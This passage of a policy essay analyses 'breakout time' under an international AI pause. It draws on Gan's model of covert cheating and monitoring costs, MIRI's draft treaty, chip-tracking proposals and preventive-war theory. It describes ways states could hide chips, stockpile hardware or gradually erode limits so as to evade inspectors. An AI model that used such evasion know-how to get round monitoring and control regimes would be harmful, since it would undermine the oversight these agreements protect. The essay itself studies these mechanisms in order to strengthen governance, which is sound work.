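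The three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is only moderate evidence that the dates are right, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed, although they tried to pick them before looking at the results.

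The update also clarified that the dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes them more useful for estimating breakout time, because a government would not slow its companies down during a breakout. But the dates apply to a leading company acting alone, so they may be too late for a government that pools the chips of several companies.

### What a factor of three does to a standard

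*AI breakout time* allows for estimates that are three times too long, but it does not give the probability of an error that large. Suppose the median estimate is three years and the 90% range is a factor of three either way, from one year to nine. There is then a 5% chance that the program would reach the threshold in less than a year. If the median is one year and the error is the same, there is a 5% chance that the program would reach it in less than four months.

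The table extends this to other medians. This assumes that estimates are as likely to be too long by a given factor as too short by the same factor, and that large errors are rarer than small ones, as in a bell curve.

| Median breakout time | 5% chance of less than | Chance of less than one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 months | 50% |
| 2 years | 8 months | 15% |
| 3 years | 1 year | 5% |
| 5 years | 20 months | 0.8% |

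These are the chances that the warning would be too short if the program broke out, which it may never do. The two ends of the proposed range of two to three years offer quite different protection. For a rival that needs a year to respond, the risk of having too little time would be 15% at two years and 5% at three.

Overestimating breakout time is worse than underestimating it. An overestimate may leave the rival with no effective response, while an underestimate means companies have given up some chips or models unnecessarily. A standard should therefore limit the chance of a short breakout time, for example by requiring a 95% probability that breakout would take at least 12 months. A standard based on the median would treat a program with a range of two to four and a half years the same as one with a range of seven months to 15 years, since both have a median of three years.

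Basing the standard on a low percentile of estimated breakout time would also reward openness. With an error of a factor of three, the median estimate must be three years to give a 95% chance that breakout would take at least one year. If inspections reduced the error to a factor of one and a half, a median of 18 months would be enough, and the program could keep more of its chips or a stronger model. Under a median standard, a government that let inspectors in would gain nothing from the greater certainty.

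The disadvantage of using a low percentile is that forecasters know least about the extremes. One contributor to the AI Futures Project's update thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60% by judgement. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, the forecaster also gave a 25% chance that the next stage, from automated coder to expert-level AI, would have to take at least six months. A low percentile depends heavily on adjustments like these, and two governments could argue about them indefinitely.

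The error may be larger than a factor of three. Alexander's estimate of the gap has a median of four years, with a 25% chance that the gap is under one year. If the bell curve also describes the lower half of his estimate, there is a 5% chance that the gap lasts less than about seven weeks, which is nearly 30 times shorter than the median. His gap is not a breakout time, and he may not have meant his estimate to be precise at that extreme. But if the error is that large, no realistic limit on chips would give a rival 95% confidence in a year of warning.

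### Evidence that could narrow the range

The AI Futures Project attributes most of its uncertainty about the compute rule to not knowing how fast software is improving now, so better data on this would help most to refine the rule. If such data narrowed the estimated slowdown for each tenfold cut in compute from 3.5–8 times to 5–7 times, then by the rough calculation above, the range for a covert project with 500,000 chips would shrink from 6–22 years to 11–18.

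The group also wants to know how much progress would slow if companies could not run very large experiments. Existing tests of how compute affects capability are limited. Whitfill and co-authors checked their model against two families of language models, and the gains from more compute seemed to level off a little among the largest models. A company could test the compute rule more directly by giving one research team a tenth of its usual chips for several months and comparing the results, though this would show only the effect of a cut of that size.

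Tracing chips would rule out some bad possibilities even if the science stayed uncertain. If governments could reduce the most that China might hide from 1.4% of the world's chips to 0.5%, the worst-case breakout time would rise from under four years to about eight. Security tests at AI companies could similarly show how likely a covert project is to start from a stolen model. Unlike forecasting research, this work changes the breakout time as well as the estimate, because chips that inspectors find can no longer be used for hidden research.

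Waiting for another year of data might not help. The AI Futures Project said its uncertainty should shrink on average over the following year but could easily grow. If progress stays fast, the uncertainty will probably shrink slightly. If progress slows, the possible dates will spread over more years, and growth in compute and staff will be harder to predict that far ahead. The median breakout time would then rise while its lowest percentiles might hardly move. A program could argue for looser limits, which a cautious rival would have good reason to refuse.

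## Would the time stay longer than a rival needs to respond?

If the world keeps building AI chips during a pause, breakout time will probably soon fall below the time a rival needs to respond. A program that obeys every limit still gets closer to the threshold as its stock of chips grows, while its rival still needs just as much time to notice a breakout and respond. An agreement can slow or even stop this process, but a ban on large training runs is not enough.

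### The test

A rival can safely wait as long as

breakout time > detection + confirmation + decision + response

Detection is the time from the first forbidden step until an outsider notices it. Confirmation is the time needed to rule out a mistake, decision is the time governments take to choose what to do, and response is the time their action takes to work. For a rival that mainly fears losing its lead, the relevant measure is catch-up time instead of breakout time.

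Rivals would quickly detect an open breakout. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls for continuous on-site monitoring of every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, so expelling the inspectors would itself alert them. Hidden chips are harder to detect. According to the draft's commentary, sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 are, and the search may become quite difficult below 100. Each country would update its list of chips at least every 90 days, so a diverted cluster could stay on the list for three months.

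Confirming a violation could take about a week under the draft treaty's deadlines. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation fails, inspectors can demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, though a government might also refuse in order to protect military secrets.

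The time a rival needs to decide is the hardest part to estimate, because it depends on politics. The draft calls for governments to try sanctions and the UN Security Council before they use force, except in emergencies, and sets no deadline.

A rival could respond quickly if it only has to restart a paused program, since its chips are already running other work. Responding takes much longer if the rival must build data centers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale AI data center is 12 months, and that the fastest expansion of a leading company's data center so far took about four months.

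A rival might need a week to notice an open breakout, a week to confirm it, a month to decide and one or two months to restart its own program. That is about three months in all, so a breakout time of one year would be ample. If the rival has to build a data center first, the total is between five and a half and thirteen and a half months, and a year may be too short.

Many treaties add some warning by requiring members to announce their withdrawal in advance. The START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, required six months' notice, and its successor New START required three. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

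Finke chose a short notice period because of countries outside the agreement. If one of them suddenly acquired enough chips and began to build, members would have to be free to leave in time to stay ahead, and the fastest expansion took four months. A member that is more afraid of another member would want a longer period, to have time to respond if that member left. One clause has to serve both purposes. It also doesn't protect against a government that runs a covert project without announcing its departure.

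### Why a six-month lead can last a year

There is reason to expect breakout time to shrink during a pause, but no obvious reason to expect a rival's response time to shrink too. Gan's model calculates how fast breakout time would shrink. In its main example, both countries have agreed to pause, but the follower, which needs 12 months to close a six-month lead, secretly continues.

The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is:

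T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

G₀ is the gap in capability when the leader stops, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. The ratio u therefore compares the follower's initial progress from copying with its initial progress from research.

With u at 3.92 and δ at 0.133, the formula gives ln(4.92) ÷ 0.133, or 12 months. Copying provides four-fifths of the follower's progress at the start. The follower covers the first half of the gap in just under four months but needs another eight for the second, because it slows to a fifth of its original speed by the end.

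The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to calculate what share of the follower's progress they imply comes from copying. Nobody has measured the true share. With the same catch-up time, an eight-month lead would imply a share of 58%, and a four-month lead would imply 94%.

### Why the time shrinks during a pause

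In the model, compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, because companies keep buying chips to serve customers. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after a year of pause has the same gap to close, but its research is twice as fast as when the pause began.

The simple formula gives most of the effect. Doubling *a* halves *u* to 1.96, which cuts the catch-up time to ln(2.96) ÷ 0.133, or 8.2 months. After two years, the follower's research is four times as fast, and the catch-up time falls to 5.1 months. In Gan's full model, where chips and AI also keep improving while the follower catches up, the two times are 8.61 and 5.74 months.

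Neither country's best model has improved in the meantime, so inspectors who tested both would measure the same gap as on the first day. The leader, however, would have less than half as long to respond. A promise to detect any secret program within ten months can therefore be sufficient at the start of the pause but not a year later, even if inspectors keep it.

### How much monitoring would the two countries pay for?

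Gan then asks when both countries would prefer to keep the agreement. Each country assigns a value to four outcomes: 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks out and gets away with it, and 0.6 if it waits while the other breaks out. These values combine the chance of a catastrophe, the benefit of strategic control and the cost of development. Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

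With monitoring, a cheater risks discovery. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its program and both end up in the race, worth 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive when its average value is no higher than 2.5:

3.2 × (chance of escaping) + 1.0 × (chance of getting caught) ≤ 2.5

This holds when the chance of escaping is 68% or less, so the inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching the cheater in time. If they make discoveries at random, averaging m a month, and the follower needs w months to catch up, the chance of escaping is e^(−mw). So mw must be at least 0.383, which means m has to rise as w shrinks.

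Each country gains only 1.5 from pausing instead of racing. Gan assumes that monitoring at a rate of one finding a month would cost each country 27 in the same units, so neither would pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the critical window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this window 18.9 months into the pause, after which enough monitoring to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

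| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 the pause is worth less than the race, which is worth 1.0. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would refuse to pay for the inspections.

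This standard would not satisfy a wary rival, because it requires only that the expected losses from cheating exceed the expected gains. At the start of the pause, the cheapest sufficient monitoring takes 31 months on average to discover a cheater, and a follower that cheats has a 68% chance of success. Even with the most monitoring that the two countries would pay for, the cheater's chance of success is 51%. To reduce it to 5%, inspectors would have to discover a cheater in four months on average, and monitoring would have to cost less than a quarter of what Gan assumes. A government that believes its rival weighs costs and benefits might accept this standard, but most governments that fear a surprise attack would not.

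### When the rivals are evenly matched

The main example has a clear leader, whose lead provides the time. If both countries have equally good models, a cheater is ahead from the first day, so catch-up time is zero. Gan asks instead how long the cheater would need to build a lead large enough to be decisive:

w = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

Here w is the time the other country has, and d is the months since the pause began. Δ is the decisive lead, measured in the months of full-speed work it would have taken at the start. γ is the growth rate of research speed, which is ln(2)/12, or 0.0578 a month, when that speed doubles every year.

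If a 12-month lead is decisive, e^(γΔ) equals 2 and w is 12 months at the start of the pause. After a year, e^(−γd) is one half, so w falls to ln(1.5) ÷ 0.0578, or 7.02 months. After two years, it is ln(1.25) ÷ 0.0578, or 3.86 months.

These numbers arise because, when research speed grows exponentially, the work done in any period is proportional to how much the speed rises. In the first year it rises from 1 to 2. A program that starts a year later begins at 2 and has done the same work when it reaches 3, which takes seven months. One that starts after two years only has to go from 4 to 5.

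With the same payoffs and monitoring costs as before, an agreement between equals would last until month 12.4. If a six-month lead were decisive, the agreement could not begin.

The same formula gives a breakout time in the strict sense. If a leading program pauses at automated engineering, the lower of Gan's two milestones, while its compute keeps growing, its breakout time to the superhuman scientist falls from 18 months to 11.2 months after one year, 6.5 after two and 3.6 after three. Under an agreement meant to guarantee a year of warning, the actual warning time would fall below a year after about ten months, even if everyone complied.

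With equal chips, a country whose models are six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries would never agree at the cost Gan assumes. They could agree at half that cost, but by the same equations the agreement would last only about five months. American limits on China's chips therefore make a deal easier to monitor, which gives China a reason to reject a deal that keeps those limits.

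### How far to trust these dates

Month 18.9 comes from a worked example, and small changes to the inputs can shift it by several months. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. In the main example, each country expects half of the control if both race. If the leader expected 55% instead, the follower would have less to gain from pausing, and the agreement would end in month 10.8. If the leader expected 45%, the agreement would last until month 25.7. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would end in month 10.9.

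The payoffs also assume milder risks than the scenario they accompany, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. Using the scenario's risks, Gan finds that a leader who caught a cheater would at first rather keep waiting than join such a race. The threat to restart is therefore not believable until month 6.1, when safety research has made the race less deadly, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

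The most serious limitation is that Gan treats overtaking the paused leader as winning, though the follower can still lose its lead after the leader restarts. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen model, but the leader still reaches the superhuman scientist first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level.

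Whether the shrinking catch-up time is dangerous therefore depends on what a country could do with a temporary lead. If the follower could use its lead at once, for example to disable the other country's data centers, the difference between 12 months and six matters a great deal. A follower this weak is not much of a threat if only the final milestone matters, though one with more chips could be.

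The finding that response time shrinks is more reliable than the dates. In every case Gan tried where a country had any time to respond, it had less after two years of pause. Lengthening the final stretch from 18 months to 36 moved the end of the agreement by less than a week. Response time shrinks because compute grows while models stay frozen, and Plan A would produce the same conditions for years.

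### Freezing the chips

In Gan's model, the whole effect comes from growing compute, so a fixed stock of chips would stop it. By the simple formula, halving the growth rate doubles how long it takes for the catch-up time to become critical.

MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, but it doesn't require a limit or give a number for one. The limit would let countries replace old chips and expand modestly without building up a stock that shortens breakout time. Any limit would have to be on performance instead of the number of chips, because a replacement is usually faster than the chip it replaces. The draft also restricts research on better chips, which solves part of this problem.

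A freeze would mean giving up a lot of computing power. At Gan's growth rate, companies would otherwise have 16 times as much compute after two years, most of which could serve customers. Destroying the chips would mean giving up even more, but it would lengthen breakout time much further. According to the draft's commentary, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if everyone had dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them. MIRI decided against this because it thinks inspectors can track chips well enough, and because it wants people to keep the benefits of existing AI. It puts more trust in detection and enforcement than in a long breakout time.

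### Lowering the training limit

The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times the limit.

Such a limit matters because it sets a country's starting point, even though a country that breaks out will ignore it. That starting point moves closer to the threshold as training methods improve.

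To keep the breakout time constant, the limit would have to fall. The draft uses an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability drop threefold a year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ operations to about 3 × 10²³ after one year, and to 10²² in a little over four years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would have to reach 10²² in two and a half years. Lowering the limit further would be of little use, because 16 unmonitored H100s can complete a run of 10²² operations in a week.

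The limit on unmonitored chips has the same weakness. Today those 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which makes a secret run impractical. If methods improve threefold a year, a run started a year from now could produce an equally good model in eight months, and one started a year later could do so in under three months.

The draft lets the head of its technical agency lower the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either Washington or Beijing can veto it. Each reduction would hurt some companies more than others, so a schedule of reductions agreed in advance might be more likely to last than reductions voted on one at a time.

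The draft also has to cover stronger models that already exist. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published many of them. The draft lets people keep running these models but bans further training that uses more than 10²³ operations. A breakout would start from the best of these models, and limits on new training cannot make them less capable.

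### Restricting research

MIRI's draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better methods undermine both limits. The draft exempts work on specific uses such as drug discovery or self-driving cars. Monitored training runs could use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

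Governments would enforce this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in some organisations and protecting whistleblowers. The paper considers this feasible because it estimates that only a few hundred of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies are critical. But it also notes that a handful of people with ordinary computers could explore a new approach unnoticed.

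A single such discovery could do more damage than years of gradual progress, which at least gives inspectors time to adjust the limits. The draft cites an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress at the time.

One of the draft's assumptions is out of date. In 2025 it said that existing AI systems were not obviously good enough to help much with building better ones, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about how people used finished models. By October 2026, METR was attributing most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. A research ban would now have to cover research done by permitted models, so inspectors would have to watch what users ask those models to do. The draft warns that this is harder and more invasive.

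Some technical limits would take time to undo. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so inspectors could require slow cables between the chips. A company could still run models for its customers, but in a breakout it would have to rewire its data centers before it could train anything large. That might add weeks or months, although the draft does not estimate how many.

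### Making monitoring cheaper and responses faster

In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement. A slow response also shortens the agreement, which ends in month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its program and in month 10.9 if it needs two. Governments could also make the pause more valuable. If both countries did the same amount of safety research and could verify it, the lower risk would keep the agreement worthwhile until about month 25.5.

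Chips that report their own activity could reduce the cost. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing, or block forbidden work. Inspectors would check the factories and take some finished chips apart. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 doctored ones.

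Such chips may arrive too late. MIRI relies on an estimate that a version able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, plus another year or two to add to existing chips. An agreement that could last only 19 months without cheaper monitoring would end before this version was ready, unless development started well before the pause.

Whether chips only report forbidden work or block it affects how quickly a rival can respond. If they only report it, a country that catches a cheater can drop its own limits immediately. If they block it, a cheater that has secretly found a way around the lock can race ahead while its rival's chips remain locked. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on reporting would probably be more stable. But reporting leaves every country with a large stock of unlocked chips, so if the agreement collapsed,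 the resulting race could be extremely fast.

Their model of the decision to cheat is simpler than Gan's and leaves out the cost of monitoring. Suppose each side values winning the race 1.5 times as much as the agreement and expects a race to end in catastrophe 10% of the time. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first to cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold drops to 56%, and even a modest head start would make cheating tempting.

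### Ending the pause on schedule

A short pause needs less monitoring. In Gan's main example, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, so if the pause is shorter than that, the leader restarts while it is still ahead, even if it never discovers the cheating. Renewing the pause without checking for cheating removes this protection, because a follower that began cheating in the first term can continue into the second. Before each renewal, the governments would need to check thoroughly that nobody had used the previous term to advance. They would also need to shorten the terms over time, since a follower that began cheating after a year of pause would catch up in 8.61 months.

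Both programs restart with more chips than they had when they stopped, so the final stretch goes faster. After a 36-month pause, it takes less than four months instead of 18, which leaves governments and safety researchers far less time to react to what they see along the way.

Finke recommends a much longer first term of five years. During that time, a new international organisation would propose conditions for allowing more powerful training, and the members would then adopt them, extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke warns that companies expecting the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to race. Five years is more than three times as long as Gan's example could last, so to last that long, such an agreement would need frozen chips, much cheaper monitoring or a weaker follower.

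### Leaving the agreement

MIRI's draft has no end date, but a country may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Arms control treaties often use that phrase. Unusually, the draft also requires the country, during those 12 months and under supervision, to remove its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable.

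If a country handed over its chips when it left the agreement, its breakout time would get longer, because it would have to rebuild its chip supply from almost nothing. Iran, by contrast, kept its centrifuges and expertise when the nuclear deal collapsed, and its breakout time shrank. But a government that wants to leave because it thinks its survival depends on AI is the least likely to hand over its chips. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

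The draft mentions stronger arrangements but sets them aside. American and Chinese officials could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips. New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Countries could also place important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. All of these would make a rival's response almost immediate, so even a short breakout time might be long enough. They would also give each government the power to cripple the other's economy, which neither is likely to accept soon.

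Without such arrangements, the draft relies on Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. The draft also requires governments to gather chips at declared sites, partly so that others can disable them quickly if necessary. Gathering the chips shortens the time a rival needs to respond but doesn't lengthen the breakout time, and it makes each country's most valuable computers easier for its rival to destroy.

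## Would a published breakout time make an attack less likely?

A long breakout time that a rival can check should make an attack less likely, because the rival can wait at little risk. Publishing a short or falling one could make an attack more likely. Breakout time measures only how much warning the rival would get. When deciding whether to attack, the rival also has to judge whether the other country intends to break the limits at all.

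### Why states attack rivals that are getting stronger

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one, and gave two main reasons. First, governments know things about their own strength and resolve that others don't, and they can gain by bluffing. Second, they can't always trust each other to keep a deal, because no higher authority enforces it.

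Preventive war comes mainly from a problem of trust. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise not to demand more later, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise. So its declining rival may fight now, while its chances are still good, even if neither state wants conquest or misreads the other. The rival may do so even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because a peace on the stronger state's terms may be bad enough. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia could not convincingly promise that it would show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

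Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for when states that care enough about the future will fight:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Δ is the coming rise in the growing state's chance of winning a war, and d is the share of the disputed value that war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of that value (d = 0.2), the declining state prefers to fight when Δ is more than 25 percentage points (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). If war destroys half or more, no Δ is large enough. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half, but covert sabotage of a data center might destroy very little if it didn't escalate.

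Powell finds that several kinds of conflict share the danger that power will shift so far and so fast that no believable promise can compensate the side losing ground. Breakout time estimates how fast such a shift could happen. A government can lengthen its breakout time by giving up chips, and Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to limit its new strength if that averts an attack.

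Agreeing on the estimate doesn't solve the problem of trust, however. In Fearon's model, preventive war happens partly because both sides agree about how power is changing. If Washington and Beijing both accept that one country's program is six months from a decisive capability, they are less likely to fight over a misunderstanding, but the other country has a stronger reason to attack.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and there is peace. A state that can hide its investment may be tempted to present its new strength as a fait accompli, and its rival, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence.

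David Lake, a political scientist who replied to them on the blog Duck of Minerva, stressed the lag in this model between investing in weapons and becoming stronger. The rival can attack during that lag, and breakout time is an estimate of it. The rival wants the lag to be long, but a state that expects to be attacked anyway has a reason to keep it short.

### When an attack pays

A rough condition brings these ideas together. Attacking pays if

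chance of a dash × chance that the response comes too late × loss > cost of attacking

A *dash* is an attempt to break the limits and reach the threshold. The loss is what the rival would suffer if the dash succeeded, and the drawbacks of attacking include retaliation and the risk of a wider war.

Suppose the loss is 100 and the rival loses 5 by attacking. The rival needs a year to respond, and estimates of breakout time can be wrong by a factor of three, as in the earlier calculation of how error affects a standard. The table gives the expected loss from waiting, and the rival does better by attacking where that loss is above 5.

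| Median breakout time | Chance the response is too late | Expected loss if a dash is 5% likely | If 20% likely | If 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 years | 15% | 0.75 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 3 years | 5% | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 5 years | 0.8% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

A rival that thinks a dash is 20% likely would attack if the breakout time were one year but wait if it were two. A rival that thinks a dash is 50% likely would still attack at two years. A rival that puts the chance at 5% or less would not gain by attacking at any breakout time, even if its response to a dash were certain to come too late.

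The published number directly changes only the chance that the response comes too late. It doesn't show what the other government intends, so two rivals could accept the same estimate and reach opposite decisions. A long breakout time may indirectly discourage a dash, because a government that expects to be caught in time has less to gain from trying. Accepting burdensome limits can also be evidence of good intentions, but by Fearon's reasoning about signals, only if a government planning a dash would have refused them.

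The harm an attack would bring on the attacker matters just as much. If that harm is 1 instead of 5 because the attack is a deniable cyberattack, waiting becomes the better choice for a rival that thinks a dash is 50% likely only when the median breakout time reaches almost four years. But the condition assumes that the attack works. If it prevents only half of the expected loss, then at a median breakout time of one year, attacking is only as good as waiting for the rival that thinks a dash is 20% likely.

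Cases of *nuclear latency*, the ability to build a bomb quickly without having built one, also suggest that breakout time is only one factor in a decision to attack. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium and an advanced nuclear industry, but no rival has attacked its plants. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor when Iraq was much further from a bomb than Japan is. Suspicion of Iraq's intentions explains part of the difference, but Japan also has an American security guarantee, which makes attacking it far more dangerous.

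Latency also makes agreements harder to monitor. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the more proficient a state is in nuclear technology, the more closely others must watch it, because a secret effort is more likely to succeed quickly. It adds that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, since cheating on a ban would change the balance of power more. By the same logic, an agreement not to cross an AI threshold would need the closest monitoring if the first to cross it would gain a decisive advantage.

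### How large is the loss?

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that the loss would be as large as some governments fear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. He argues that even a state with AGI could not be confident of destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, partly because it could never test the plan under real conditions. Missile defenses would not make the attacker safe either, since its rival could smuggle in small bombs or release them from underwater drones near ports. If he is right, coming second in AI would be harmful but would not leave a nuclear power at its rival's mercy, and a preventive attack would rarely be worthwhile.

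But the rival acts on its own estimate of the loss. Karl Mueller, who also wrote a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is approaching. He also points out that China might prefer to let the United States get there first and then copy the technology. Attacking American data centers would defeat that plan.

Several proposals try to reduce the loss instead of buying time. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy would help a country withstand an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities. Resilience has an advantage over restraint because it doesn't depend on anyone's promises. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United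 States could do beforehand that would bind it after it gained overwhelming power. One partial answer he mentions is to build AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts to build a replacement without this rule.

Estimates of how likely an attack is differ widely. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He gives a 60% chance that, if China did expect this, it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or force. The chance of both is 42%. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that the probability of preventive war is low. These findings are compatible, because Delaney's figure includes cyberattacks and covert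 sabotage that might never lead to war.

Burdette and Demelash also think preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In that case, the leading country would be the attacker, and the relevant measure would be how long the follower needs to catch up. A follower that published a short catch-up time might frighten the government most able to attack it.

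### Arguments for publishing a number

The best argument for publishing is that leaders will act on some estimate of the time left, whether or not they have a good one. In 2025 RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the American government after AGI appeared. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that the recommendations depended on how much time participants thought they had. Those who believed AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Exercises are weak evidence of what real leaders would do, but these suggest that officials who believe they have two years left may tolerate a debate they would reject if they thought they had two weeks.

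A published breakout time could also correct a rival's estimate that is too short. If Chinese analysts believe an American program could break out in three months, but inspections support a figure of two years, publishing the evidence would remove a mistaken reason to strike.

A longer breakout time can also make up for imperfect monitoring. Suppose a rival needs four months to respond after discovering a dash, and its inspectors discover dashes at random, after two months on average. If breakout time is 12 months, the inspectors have eight months to discover a dash in time, and the chance that they miss it is about 2% (e⁻⁴). If breakout time is six months, they have only two months, and the chance rises to 37%. To get it back to 2%, they would have to discover dashes four times as fast.

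In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is possible however quickly a state could arm, as long as inspectors are certain to notice cheating and the inspections don't weaken that state. The other side would be no worse off than without a deal, because the state could arm just as fast either way and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. So a long breakout time is less important where monitoring is excellent. AI agreements will need a longer breakout time because their monitoring is likely to be poor.

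### How publication could backfire

A falling breakout time can give a rival a reason to attack early. Suppose a program's median breakout time is two years and everyone expects it to be one year by next year, as could happen if the world kept building chips during a pause. For a rival that thinks a dash is 20% likely, the expected loss from not attacking would rise from 3 to 10. If attacking next year would still mean a loss of 5, the rival can wait. But if the program is moving its chips to protected sites, and attacking would soon mean a loss of 15, a rival that waited would do better to accept the expected loss of 10 than to attack. It can avoid that by attacking now, at a loss of 5, even though today's two-year figure looks reassuring.

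A fixed standard can also turn a small change in an estimate into a crisis. If the standard is two years and analysts lower their estimate from 25 months to 23, the program no longer complies. Under the table's assumptions, the chance that a one-year response would come too late rises only from 14% to about 16.5%, and the expected loss from waiting rises from 2.7 to 3.3, still well below the loss from attacking. But opponents of the agreement could say that the other side was in breach, and a leader who had publicly promised to enforce the standard would find it hard to do nothing, even if only the forecast had changed.

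A state can also keep its published breakout time high while making preparations that the calculation leaves out. Suppose a published breakout time of two years consists of six months to obtain faster cables for linking chips, six months of experiments and a year of training. If the program stores the cables in a warehouse and does the experiments on its permitted chips, the true breakout time falls to one year while the published one stays at two.

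Coe and Vaynman explain that the most successful arms control between the world wars covered only the building of the largest warships, because governments could check those limits by spying, without inspections. The powers then competed in building cruisers, whose numbers the 1922 treaty had not limited. An AI standard based on chips would similarly push effort toward training methods and stronger unreleased models.

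Delaney describes a slower tactic, in which a country gradually adds chips and enlarges its training runs so that no single step seems worth a war. A published standard makes this harder because it gives a rival a definite limit to cite. But a program could gradually use up any margin the standard allows, and the rival would see the danger only when most of the margin was gone.

### Can rivals see each other's AI progress?

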